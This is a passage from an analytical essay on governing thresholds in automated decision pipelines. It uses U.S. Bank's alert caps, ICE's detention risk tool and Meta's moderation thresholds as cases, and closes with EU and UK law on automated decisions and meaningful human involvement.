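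These are proposals, so they show that the view is common among designers but not that it is correct. A better reason for the view is that data can show how many more honest claimants a lower threshold would refuse, but not how many such refusals are acceptable to stop one more fraud. The refused claimants don't set the threshold and usually can't see it, so they need someone in the organisation who can explain it and has the authority to change it.

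The third premise is true almost by definition, but only because it contains the word "material", and we need a test for which changes are material. The argument also applies to more than thresholds, so any other change that alters who gets attention or which errors occur would need the same approval.

### Small changes, urgent changes and expert staff

Most tuning is minor. SAS, a vendor of decision software, treats "minor threshold tuning" and message updates as low-risk changes that should move quickly, and reserves deeper review for high-impact changes such as those to eligibility rules. This is sensible up to a point, because if every adjustment needed a signature, the people signing would soon have too little time to review each one properly, like reviewers with two minutes per claim.

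It is hard to know which changes are minor, and SAS gives no rule for deciding. The size of the edit is a poor guide. In the 10,000-case example, lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.09 reroutes 200 claims, while raising it to 0.11 reroutes only 30. Tuning a threshold can also mean changing an eligibility rule, as it does when software automatically refuses every claim above an upper threshold.

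Approval can also delay urgent fixes. If criminals discover how to make forged claims score 0.08, an office with a threshold of 0.10 loses money every day it waits for a committee. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* allows a bank with an urgent need to use a new model before finishing its checks, if the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. An office could likewise make an urgent threshold change at once and have the accountable person review it soon afterwards.

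Technical staff do understand part of the trade-off best, because they know how many cases lie on each side of the line and how reliable the scores are. A director who can't follow a chart of the scores may sign whatever the engineers propose, which is much like automation bias, except that the director is deferring to an engineer instead of a machine. But knowing the probability of fraud doesn't make an engineer better qualified than others to judge how bad it is to leave an honest person unable to pay rent.

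In the system described by Wu, Nagori and colleagues, a new threshold first runs in "shadow mode", where the system records what it would have done but takes no action. Clinicians who did not design the process then judge a sample with extra cases near the cut-off. The process owner uses their judgements to weigh the burden of alerts against missed problems, picks a value and records the reason. The system has run only on past and synthetic patient data, so it is unknown whether busy hospital managers would choose well.

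### A test of materiality

California's privacy regulations contain a useful starting point. As the law firm Kegler Brown summarises them, a change in how a business processes personal information is material if it creates new negative impacts, makes known ones larger or more likely, or weakens the safeguards. The business must then update its risk assessment within 45 days.

Two features of the rule would not suit thresholds. First, the California Privacy Protection Agency says it dropped loss of benefits from an earlier draft to simplify the rule, but catching less fraud is a lost benefit, and it is half of what a threshold trades off. Second, 45 days is too long for a fast pipeline. At 10,000 cases a day, the pipeline could process 450,000 cases before the paperwork was complete.

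The Federal Reserve's guidance bases a model's materiality on its purpose and on how much of the bank's business depends on it. This identifies the important models, but some changes to those models are trivial, so a test for threshold changes has to measure the change itself. The limits below are invented examples for a benefits office.

| What might change | What to measure | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
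| Cases rerouted | Cases that take a different route, as a share of current referrals | 10 per cent |
| Harm | Wrongful payments and wrongful refusals, counted separately | A rise of 10 per cent in either |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo a mistake in time | Any new kind of refusal that takes effect before a person reads the claim |
| Effects on groups | Referrals and wrongful refusals in each group | A change of 10 per cent for any group |
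| Reviewer load | Minutes available per case | A fall of 10 per cent |

A change that crosses any one limit is material. The office should count missed frauds and wrongful refusals separately, because adding them together means deciding how many missed frauds equal one wrongful refusal, and that decision belongs to the accountable person.

Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.09 crosses three limits. Referrals rise by 20 per cent, and reviewers have 17 per cent less time for each case. If reviewers wrongly refuse 5 per cent of honest claimants, wrongful refusals rise by about nine a day from the present 32. Raising the threshold to 0.11 cuts referrals by 3 per cent and lets through about five more harmful claims than the present 186. This change is routine unless most of the 30 rerouted claims come from one small group. A very large pipeline would also need limits in absolute numbers, since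 1 per cent of a million referrals is 10,000 people.

A series of recalibrations, each immaterial on its own, can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The UK's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, expects banks to manage this risk (*Model risk management principles for banks*, 2023). Suppose an engineer raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.30 in 20 steps of 0.01. Each step removes 30 referrals, never more than 7 per cent of the current number, so no step reaches the limit for rerouted cases. By the end, the pipeline lets through 96 more harmful claims a day. If the office measures each step against the last approved setting, the fourth step brings the total reduction to 12 per cent and needs approval.

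The limits need protection too, because anyone who could raise them from 10 to 50 per cent could make most changes routine. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) describes the same problem in a group of two people, A and B, who must both approve any change. If the software calculates the required approvals as if B had already left, A can approve B's removal alone. The paper's solution is to require any change to the approval rule to be approved under the old rule. In the benefits office, whoever approves material threshold changes would also have to approve any change to the limits.

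### When the threshold stays the same

The effective threshold is the level of risk at which a case actually gets human attention. It can change even when the threshold in the settings stays the same.

Suppose the office retrains its model, and claims that used to score 0.05 now score 0.10. The threshold is still 0.10, but referrals double from 1,000 to 2,000 a day and hurried reviewers catch fewer harmful claims, as if someone had lowered the old threshold to 0.05. The change is material because another thousand people a day are waiting for a reviewer, even if the new model estimates the chance of fraud better and the policy is still to refer anyone with at least a 10 per cent chance.

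In Wu, Nagori and colleagues' system, a new model invalidates the earlier calibration. They also test each rule change on stored cases to see which outcomes differ. Newly blocked cases need review, while newly allowed cases need a named person's approval. Being stricter about newly allowed cases makes sense in a hospital, where a wrongly allowed action could injure a patient. In a benefits office, blocking someone's payment can do more damage than allowing it, so changes in either direction should need a named person's approval.

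A shift in the population is harder to govern because nobody takes an action that could be submitted for approval. If a large employer closes, thousands of people with irregular final wages may claim at once, and a model that associates irregular wages with fraud will refer many of them. An accountable person can still decide how to respond, and that decision needs approval even if it is to leave the threshold alone.

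*Changes to the IRB Approach* (2014), an older set of rules for banks, lists edits to the models that banks use to grade borrowers when calculating how much capital they need. The list includes changes to a model's assumptions about how far an economic shift would move large numbers of borrowers from one grade to another. A recession that moves those borrowers does not count, because the bank has not edited the model.

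Cuts to the number of reviewers can also go unnoticed, depending on how the office chose its threshold. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) contrasts thresholds based only on a model's predictive performance, which stay fixed when staffing changes, with thresholds that match the number of cases to the staff available. If the office in the example loses half its reviewers, the two approaches give different results:

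| After the cut | Fixed threshold | Threshold matched to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.10 | About 0.27 |
| Claims referred | 1,000 | 500 |
| Minutes per claim | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful claims caught | 252 | 234 |

Reviewers caught 324 before the cut. Unlike the fixed threshold, the matched one leaves a record in the settings, but both results come from the same staffing decision, made by a finance manager who may never have heard of the threshold.

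Sometimes a vendor changes the threshold. Suppose the office has always used the vendor's default, and a new release raises it from 0.10 to 0.15. About 150 claims a day stop going to reviewers, although nobody in the office has changed a setting. EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making*, a consultancy's commentary on guidance about internal controls, lists vendor releases among the changes that often alter risk without anyone formally raising them. Erpenbach (2026), writing on a University of Oxford law blog, advises boards to treat material model updates, changes of provider and new integrations as events that may reopen an approval. To follow that advice, the office would have to know that the default had changed. It could find out by running the same few hundred old claims through every new release and comparing where they go.

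An update may also remove an option. Suppose software pays claims that score below 0.10, refuses those above 0.86 and marks the rest "unsure" for a person to decide. If a new version has no "unsure" option, one threshold replaces the two, and everyone whose claim would have fallen between them loses human review. In the system proposed by Wu, Nagori and colleagues, local staff can't make this kind of change. They can adjust a confidence cut-off within a set range, but unresolved uncertainty can never lead to approval.

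In the last case, an engineer responds to a legitimate emergency on a Friday night by lowering the threshold to 0.05 to stop a wave of forged claims. The wave ends on Monday, but nobody changes the threshold back. The temporary measure eventually becomes the policy, and the log has no record of this because no one edited the threshold again. An expiry date would solve this by making the change lapse unless someone renewed it.

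Rodríguez Arias and colleagues build such dates into longer-term decisions. In one of their examples, a job's regulatory risk is 0.62 and rises by 0.05 a year, and the limit for automating it is 0.70. The organisation may automate the job now but must reconsider in year three. The projected risk passes the limit during the second year, but the method checks only one, three and five years ahead, so even a planned review can come too late. For an emergency threshold, a review interval of a few days would be more suitable.

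### Edit or effect

An organisation could define governance events by listing the types of change that need approval. Staff would know in advance whether they had to ask, and software could block a listed change until someone approved it. But a list of only threshold changes would not cover the retrained model, and even a long list would not cover the factory closure or the forgotten emergency setting. The list would also require approval for the harmless move from 0.10 to 0.11.

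Defining a governance event by its effect would cover all of these cases if somebody measured the effect. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) takes this approach, with oversight increasing when the rates of false alarms and missed cases shift. But an office doesn't know its rate of missed cases unless it samples below the threshold. Effects may also appear only after the harm, and the person who estimates them beforehand is often the one who wants the change.

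It is still better to define a governance event by its effect than by whether someone made an edit, because the argument for approval applies only when a change alters who gets attention or which errors occur. Edits are useful prompts to check for such effects, and someone should estimate them before any change to the model, threshold, screens, staffing or vendor's software goes live. Daily figures for referrals and minutes per case can reveal many of the shifts that occur without an edit, but not all. A new kind of fraud that scores 0.02, for example, would not change either figure, so the office would learn of it only from its samples or a tip-off.

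## Three recorded changes: a bank, an immigration agency and a social media company

The benefits office in the earlier examples is imaginary, but real organisations have changed their thresholds in similar ways, and three left enough evidence to examine. U.S. Bank limited how many suspicious transactions its software could refer to investigators. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people it wants to deport, removed "release" from the recommendations its risk tool could make. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, raised the confidence its software needed before removing a post.

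The bank's and ICE's tools were largely rule-based, and people wrote the rules and set the points. The two cases therefore don't show how accurate a trained model would be, or whether staff would defer to one more readily. They are still useful evidence about limits on referrals and changes to recommendations, because AI-assisted pipelines have these too. A threshold divides cases in the same way whether the score comes from a table of points or a neural network, and staff still have to decide whether to follow the recommendation.

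### Fitting alerts to 30 investigators

US banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more that they have reason to find suspicious. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Staff at a large bank cannot review every payment, so U.S. Bank used a commercial program called Searchspace to check transactions against rules, known as queries, and send alerts to investigators.

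According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from at least 2009 until July 2014 the bank set the program to produce a certain number of alerts each month. The program ran 22 queries, and the bank capped the six that produced the most alerts. The caps let the bank employ fewer people. For much of this time it had 25 to 30 investigators, including 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. One employee called it "a risk item" that the number of alerts staff worked on depended increasingly on staffing levels alone.

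A cap on alerts acts as a threshold that changes with the number of matches, even if nobody edits it. Suppose a query can send 500 alerts a month and keeps the most suspicious ones. If 600 transactions match the rule in March and 1,000 match in April, the number left unread rises from 100 to 500, and some of those unread in April would have reached an investigator in March. U.S. Bank faced this kind of growth in December 2009, when its anti-money laundering officer projected a 47 per cent rise in alerts while staff numbers had stayed roughly constant.

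Other practices kept more cases from investigators. The software did not raise an alert on an account that had already produced one in the past 90 days. A 2013 review of just three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. In June 2013, wire transfers triggered alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, but the bank reviewed fewer than 100.

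### What the bank learned, and then stopped learning

From 2007 the bank tested its alert limits by sampling transactions that fell below them. In November 2011 its staff concluded that, over the previous year, an average of 50 per cent of the sampled transactions had led to a suspicious activity report.

This does not show that half of all the unread transactions were criminal, because a report records only a suspicion and the bank sampled just below the limits, where the rate was probably highest. It was still a strong reason to move the limits. Under the referral rule, if half of reviews lead to a report, leaving the next transaction unread makes sense only if the burden of a review is at least half the harm of a missed report.

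Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. In April 2012 the bank stopped the sampling instead, and FinCEN concluded that it did so because the results showed it was failing to deal with the problem. The problem continued, and in about 2014 a consultant examined 68 accounts that queries had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the alert limits. The consultant found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38 per cent. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 50 per cent, but even 27 per cent is high for accounts that nobody was going to review.

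In 2009 the bank's anti-money laundering officer told the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin", and that a regulator could easily argue that the samples showed a need for more alerts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, warned it several times against basing its monitoring on the size of its staff. The bank avoided telling the OCC about the caps. When new officials took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors discouraged them from removing or disclosing the caps, and assured them that regulators already knew. In 2013 employees included the caps in a presentation for the chief executive, but the chief compliance officer took them out.

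Independent checking might have exposed the caps sooner, and the OCC had recommended it since 2008. Instead, the employee who managed Searchspace wrote the validation documents and asked a colleague to sign them. The employee told the colleague that an outside review would cost "tens of thousands" and that the colleague would be good enough until a regulator forced the bank to hire an outside reviewer.

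The bank later searched old transactions for ones it should have reported. Only some of the late reports it then filed came from suppressed alerts.

| Reason for the late reports | Reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed alerts | 1,528 | Over $318 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | Over $380 million |
| Transfers through a large money transmitter | 431 | Over $12 million |
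| All of these | 2,121 | Over $700 million |

Suppressed alerts account for 72 per cent of the late reports but only about 45 per cent of the money. Both figures understate the effect of the caps, because each search covered only six months and the bank kept the caps for at least five years.

In February 2018 FinCEN fined the bank $185 million. FinCEN said the bank would pay $70 million of this to the Treasury and cover the rest through its settlement with the Department of Justice, under which its parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million. The OCC imposed a $75 million penalty. Adding these sums together would count some of the money twice, and the penalties also covered failings unrelated to the caps. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000, saying that subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

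Limiting referrals to what staff can handle is sometimes reasonable. In the 10,000-case example, the same reviewers caught fewer harmful cases when they were sent more cases overall. U.S. Bank's limit was worse because the bank could have hired more investigators and had evidence that they would find something. FinCEN had also told the industry that it considered staff-based caps reckless.

### How ICE reduced its override rate

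When ICE arrests someone, it has to decide whether to hold them while their deportation case proceeds. The law requires detention for some people and leaves the rest to ICE's discretion. Since 2012 ICE has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment, which adds up points for factors such as criminal record and community ties. It rates each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high, and combines the two ratings into a recommendation. An officer agrees or disagrees with the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

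At first officers often disagreed with the tool. The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) examined 228,095 assessments from July 2012 to December 2013. It found that the tool made no recommendation in 18.4 per cent of cases, leaving the decision to a supervisor, and that officers overrode the tool in 21.9 per cent. The tool recommended release in only 0.6 per cent of cases in that period, or about 1,500, according to Defense One (2018).

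ICE changed the rules in August 2013 and January 2014, and told the inspector general that the override rate then fell to 7.6 per cent. The inspector general was not satisfied, because the override rate measured whether the tool agreed with what officers would have done anyway. ICE did not track how many people absconded after the tool recommended their release.

The rules stayed secret until researchers obtained them through information requests and a lawsuit that together took more than six years. Evans and Koulish (2020) published the points, the thresholds and the resulting recommendations in *Manipulating Risk*. The table shows some of the combinations for people whose detention was not required by law.

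| Danger to the public | Flight risk | 2012 to 2013 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain without bond |
| High | High | Detain, bond possible | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

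ICE also changed the cutoffs between risk levels. Until January 2014, a public-danger score of 4 or less counted as low. After that, the limit was 3. Someone with two minor traffic offences in the past five years scored 4. If their flight risk was low, the tool recommended release in 2013 but left the decision to a supervisor in 2014. In February 2015 ICE cut the score for such offences to zero, which made the same person low risk again.

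The 2014 change shows how an override rate can fall while decisions stay the same. A supervisor who detained this person in 2013 was overriding the tool and had to explain why, but in 2014 the tool left the decision to the supervisor, so there was no override to count or explain. ICE told its field offices in a memo that it expected fewer overrides and wanted the tool to match the decisions staff were already making. Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had based the change on evidence about who had fled or committed new crimes. Some of the edits made the tool more lenient, by giving more weight to family and community ties and by making people with a low danger score and a medium flight risk eligible for a release recommendation.

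ICE told the inspector general that the tool was mainly meant to make decisions consistent and align them with the agency's priorities. If so, a lower override rate is a reasonable sign of success. But the supervisor's screen still showed the result as a level of risk, and by 2015 the result described risk poorly. Under the February 2015 rules, anyone who had entered the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 received 14 points for flight risk. A score of 9 was high, and family and community ties could take off at most 6. The date matched the Obama administration's enforcement priorities and had no particular connection with whether someone would flee.

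The same update removed the tool's ability to recommend bond, a payment that lets a person leave detention. Supervisors could still set bond, but in New York they almost stopped doing so. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports 559 people detained with the option of bond in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. These totals come from one field office at a time when enforcement policy was also changing, so they cannot isolate the tool's effect.

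### Removing the word "release"

On 5 June 2017 ICE removed the release recommendation as well, so the tool could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, estimated the effect using a regression discontinuity in time, which compared decisions made shortly before and shortly after that date. If arrests, staffing and attitudes change gradually, a sudden jump on one day probably comes from something that happened that day.

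Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10 per cent of decisions to about 5 per cent. That is about 50 more people in detention per 1,000 decisions. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, yet officers overrode that recommendation only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

The second human check therefore strengthened the change. An officer who thought the tool was wrong about someone needed a supervisor to agree, and supervisors were less willing to agree than they had been in May.

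Hausman found that even before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Judges in criminal cases, by contrast, have sometimes overridden more than half of the recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that the difference may arise because ICE officers are not independent and answer to the agency that sets the recommendations.

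ICE's spokesperson correctly told Vice that deportation officers always make the final decision, and they did so throughout the period when releases halved.

### Was it the tool or the policy?

ICE changed the tool because government policy had changed. President Trump signed an executive order on immigration enforcement in January 2017, and the homeland security secretary then told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention* quotes an official statement that the agency removed the release recommendation to bring its processes into line with an executive order of this kind. Releases might have fallen even if the tool had stayed the same.

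Koulish and Evans report that in February 2017, supervisors in New York overrode about 15 per cent of the tool's recommendations for people who posed a low risk to the public. By May, the rate was almost 40 per cent. It fell quickly in June, when the tool stopped recommending release and supervisors no longer had to override it to detain someone. Koulish and Evans argue that the overrides helped to bring about the new rules. *The Human Factor*, another study of the tool, likewise finds that local context affected both how officers used it and how ICE edited it.

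Hausman's method can separate a sudden change from a gradual shift in attitudes. If the release rate had slipped from 12 to 10 per cent between February and early June and then dropped to 5 per cent overnight, the method would attribute only the last five points to the change in June. It is less able to separate the effects of changes made on the same day. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds and altered the flight-risk scores, and Hausman cannot say how much of the effect came from the scores and how much from the recommendations. If managers told officers about the new policy when they introduced the new software, the estimate would include the effect of that message too.

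It is also unclear what the officers were responding to. Some may have trusted the recommendation. Others may have noticed that the software no longer recommended "release" and concluded that their managers didn't want anyone released, in which case a memo might have worked just as well. The result is strong evidence that ICE carried out a policy through its software, but weaker evidence of automation bias. To separate the two explanations, ICE would have had to announce the policy everywhere on one date and update the software in different offices on different dates.

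Before-and-after figures are much less reliable here. Evans and Koulish repeat a Reuters finding that the detention rate for people with no criminal history tripled after the change. But ICE was also arresting more low-risk people. In New York, their share of those detained without bond rose from about 15 per cent to more than 30 per cent soon after the inauguration, before the tool changed.

### Meta's higher bar for removing posts

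In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. Its automated systems would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations of its rules, but for less severe violations it would rely more on users to report a post first. The systems would also need more confidence that a post broke the rules before removing it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company had since raised its thresholds, switched off some systems that made too many mistakes, and sometimes required several layers of review. The report does not give the old or new thresholds.

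Meta had good reason to act because in December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one to two of every ten removals were mistakes. Digital rights groups had complained about such errors for years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging caused mistakes and pointed to reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content (EFF, 2025).

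Meta reported that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 per cent. Over the period to the end of March, the prevalence of harmful content, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks the rules, hardly changed for most types. The two exceptions were on Facebook, where bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent, and violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Meta called both increases small, but the second is a rise of roughly 30 to 50 per cent. The company attributed this second increase partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

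The fall in mistakes is hard to interpret because, as Social Media Today points out, a company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement is no better. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, total removals fell by as much as half. If a company removes 10 million posts and 15 per cent of the removals are wrong, it makes 1.5 million mistakes. If it removes 5 million with the same error rate, it makes 750,000 and can truthfully report that it has halved its mistakes.

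Precision, the share of removals that are correct, avoids this problem, but it usually rises with the threshold because the software then acts only on the clearest cases. Suppose the 10,000 cases in the earlier example were posts, and software removed everything above the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.30, with no change to the model, would cut wrongful removals from 640 to 160, a fall of 75 per cent, and raise precision from 36 to 60 per cent. It would also leave up 270 harmful posts instead of 150.

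Meta's latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision as about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram. If the figures are comparable, that is a modest improvement on the 80 to 90 per cent implied by Meta's estimate for December 2024. The earlier estimate left out action against large spam attacks.

The company also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. That could still mean up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts. Progress has not been steady either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that the number of wrongful removals more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025.

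### What Meta's own figures cannot settle

Prevalence, the share of views that are of rule-breaking posts, is the most important figure for the other side of the trade-off. Meta changed what it measures by relaxing some of its rules at the same time as it raised the thresholds. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, points out that the company now measures harmful content against the looser rules. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 views were of posts that broke the old rules, and the new rules allowed the posts behind three of those views. Prevalence would fall to 7 in 10,000, although people would be seeing the same posts.

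Prevalence figures also depend on how reviewers label the samples. One of Meta's reports, quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, attributes a change in prevalence largely to better training and new procedures for reviewers, which altered their labelling. Meta has since said that it will use AI to help measure prevalence, so future figures may not be comparable with these either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also announced a move from quarterly to twice-yearly publication, to fit the timing of reports that regulators require, which will leave fewer chances to check the figures.

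Even with perfect measurements, nobody outside Meta could tell what effect the higher thresholds had, because within a few months the company also switched off some systems, improved others, added reviews and asked users to report more. Bullying posts also surged in March. ICE changed several things at once too, but on a known day, and Hausman could examine individual decisions from before and after it, whereas Meta publishes only totals. Meta could have learned much more by keeping the old thresholds for a random share of posts and judging both groups by the same rules.

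Totals and averages for all users also don't show which groups are affected. SMEX cites a 2025 report by GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, which describes more harmful content aimed at LGBTQ people after the change. The report doesn't measure prevalence, but together with EFF's complaint about wrongful removals, it raises the possibility that the same people lost posts under the old threshold and received more abuse under the new one.

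### How the three changes compare

| | U.S. Bank | ICE in 2017 | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the change? | Compliance managers, to save on staff | The agency, to carry out an executive order | The company, to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes |
| Who knew at the time? | Staff and managers, but not the regulator | The officers who used the tool | The public, except for the actual thresholds |
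| What did the organisation measure? | Reports from samples below the limits, until April 2012 | How often staff overrode the tool | Wrongful removals and prevalence, by its own methods |
| Who bore the errors? | Anyone harmed by crimes that the bank did not report | People in detention who would otherwise have gone home | Users who lost posts before, and users who saw or received abuse after |

Somebody chose each of these changes, so two smaller effects are better examples of policy changing by accident. As the number of alerts grew, U.S. Bank's fixed caps excluded more suspicious transactions without anyone choosing each month's threshold. When ICE edited its rules in 2014 to reduce overrides, it moved people with two traffic offences out of the low-risk group, and there is no evidence that anyone had first decided they were dangerous.

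Secrecy was a bigger problem than accident. The public learned only a year later, through a Reuters investigation, that ICE had removed the release recommendation. In a court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), the group's expert witness had to infer from patterns in the data roughly when bond and release had disappeared from the tool. It may also have been unclear inside ICE who was responsible. *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, HSToday's summary of a 2024 inspector general's report, says that the office in charge of the process closed in January 2017, five months before the change, and that ICE never gave the job to another office. The inspector general also found that ICE had failed to assess a third of the people it detained.

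All three changes were large enough to count as governance events, but only Meta explained its change to outsiders at the time. Its announcement allowed critics to argue about the change within days, while U.S. Bank's customers and ICE's detainees had no announcement to respond to.

U.S. Bank behaved worst of the three but had the most useful evidence, because it sampled the cases it was choosing to ignore. ICE's override rate and Meta's count of mistakes are less useful because both can improve when an organisation moves a threshold, even if its decisions get no better.

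The people affected by the errors had very different chances of correcting them. A Facebook user can appeal against a removal or report an abusive post. Someone in immigration detention can ask a judge for release, but may wait weeks for a hearing, often without a lawyer, and the judge does not see the tool's assessment. The victims of a fraud that U.S. Bank failed to report had no decision to appeal against and no way of knowing that an alert had been possible.

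## What the law treats as the decision and who must answer for it

To challenge an outcome in law, a person usually has to identify a decision and who made it. This can be difficult in a pipeline, because a credit agency can say it only supplied a score, and a bank can say it relied on the agency. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced this problem in 2023.

### When a score is the decision

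SCHUFA, a German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders and other businesses. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

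The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The court reads the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

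The court held that producing the score could meet all three conditions. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. On the third condition, it relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. It concluded that a score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way.

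The court was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to explain it but generally couldn't, because it did not have the information.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that a score was less clearly a decision than a loan refusal was, and that the court settled the point by relying on the German court's account of what lenders do. A score's legal status therefore depends on how lenders use it. Suppose two lenders buy scores from the same agency. The first refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and the second refuses 55 after its staff have read their payslips. On the court's reasoning, the score is a decision about the first lender's applicants but probably not about the second's. The judgment gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether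 the score would be a decision if a lender refused 80. If the second lender dismissed its reviewers and began refusing everyone with a low score, the agency's score could become a decision without any change to the agency's software.

A later case dealt with what the person can find out. According to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer, CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which told CK little about how it had reached the assessment. On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to all relevant information about the procedure and principles used to process their data, as Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains. The judgment suggests that a company could meet this duty by explaining how different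 personal data would have changed the result. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, concludes from SCHUFA and national cases that explainable AI is essential to meeting these duties. But applicants may need an explanation of the operator's cutoff as well as their score. Someone who learns that two missed payments lowered their score to 0.38 still doesn't know that the operator accepts anyone above 0.40, or why it chose that figure.

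### How much a person has to do

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid it by involving a person in the decision. The article does not specify how involved the person must be. EU data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that the oversight must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

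The UK now applies a similar test. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may make most such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

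The same Act sets a weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore seem not to count as entirely automated if an official could have stepped in but never looked at it. The general test would require the official to take a real part in the decision.

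*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what human involvement requires. The reviewer should be trained to understand the system, should consider the relevant data, and should have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. The review must take place every time, before the organisation applies the decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Below-threshold sampling can reveal a pipeline's errors, but it does not change the legal status of the cases outside the sample.

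Designing the system does not count either, because designers work long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. The same reasoning should apply to a manager who sets a threshold of 0.10 in January. That threshold affects a claim that scores 0.09 in June, but the manager is not involved in that claim.

The ICO accepts that software sometimes only applies a manager's rule. For example, if a business decides which payment cards to take and its software rejects the others, the human made the decision. But when a lettings platform analyses people's rental and payment history and then automatically allows or prevents a lease, the ICO treats that as a decision by the system. By this logic, "refer every claim above £2,000" is probably a human's rule, while "refuse every claim with a fraud score above 0.86" depends on the software's assessment of the claimant.

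Referral can itself be a decision. The ICO's draft *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of hospital software that predicts how urgently patients need care and sorts them accordingly. The ICO regards this as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved, even though a doctor will presumably treat every patient eventually. The order matters because a patient can come to harm while waiting. A benefits office that delays an advance by sending it to a reviewer might be in the same position if the claimant needs the money for food that week, though the draft does not discuss that example. A delay of an hour would be much less likely to count as significant.

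### One process, two kinds of decision

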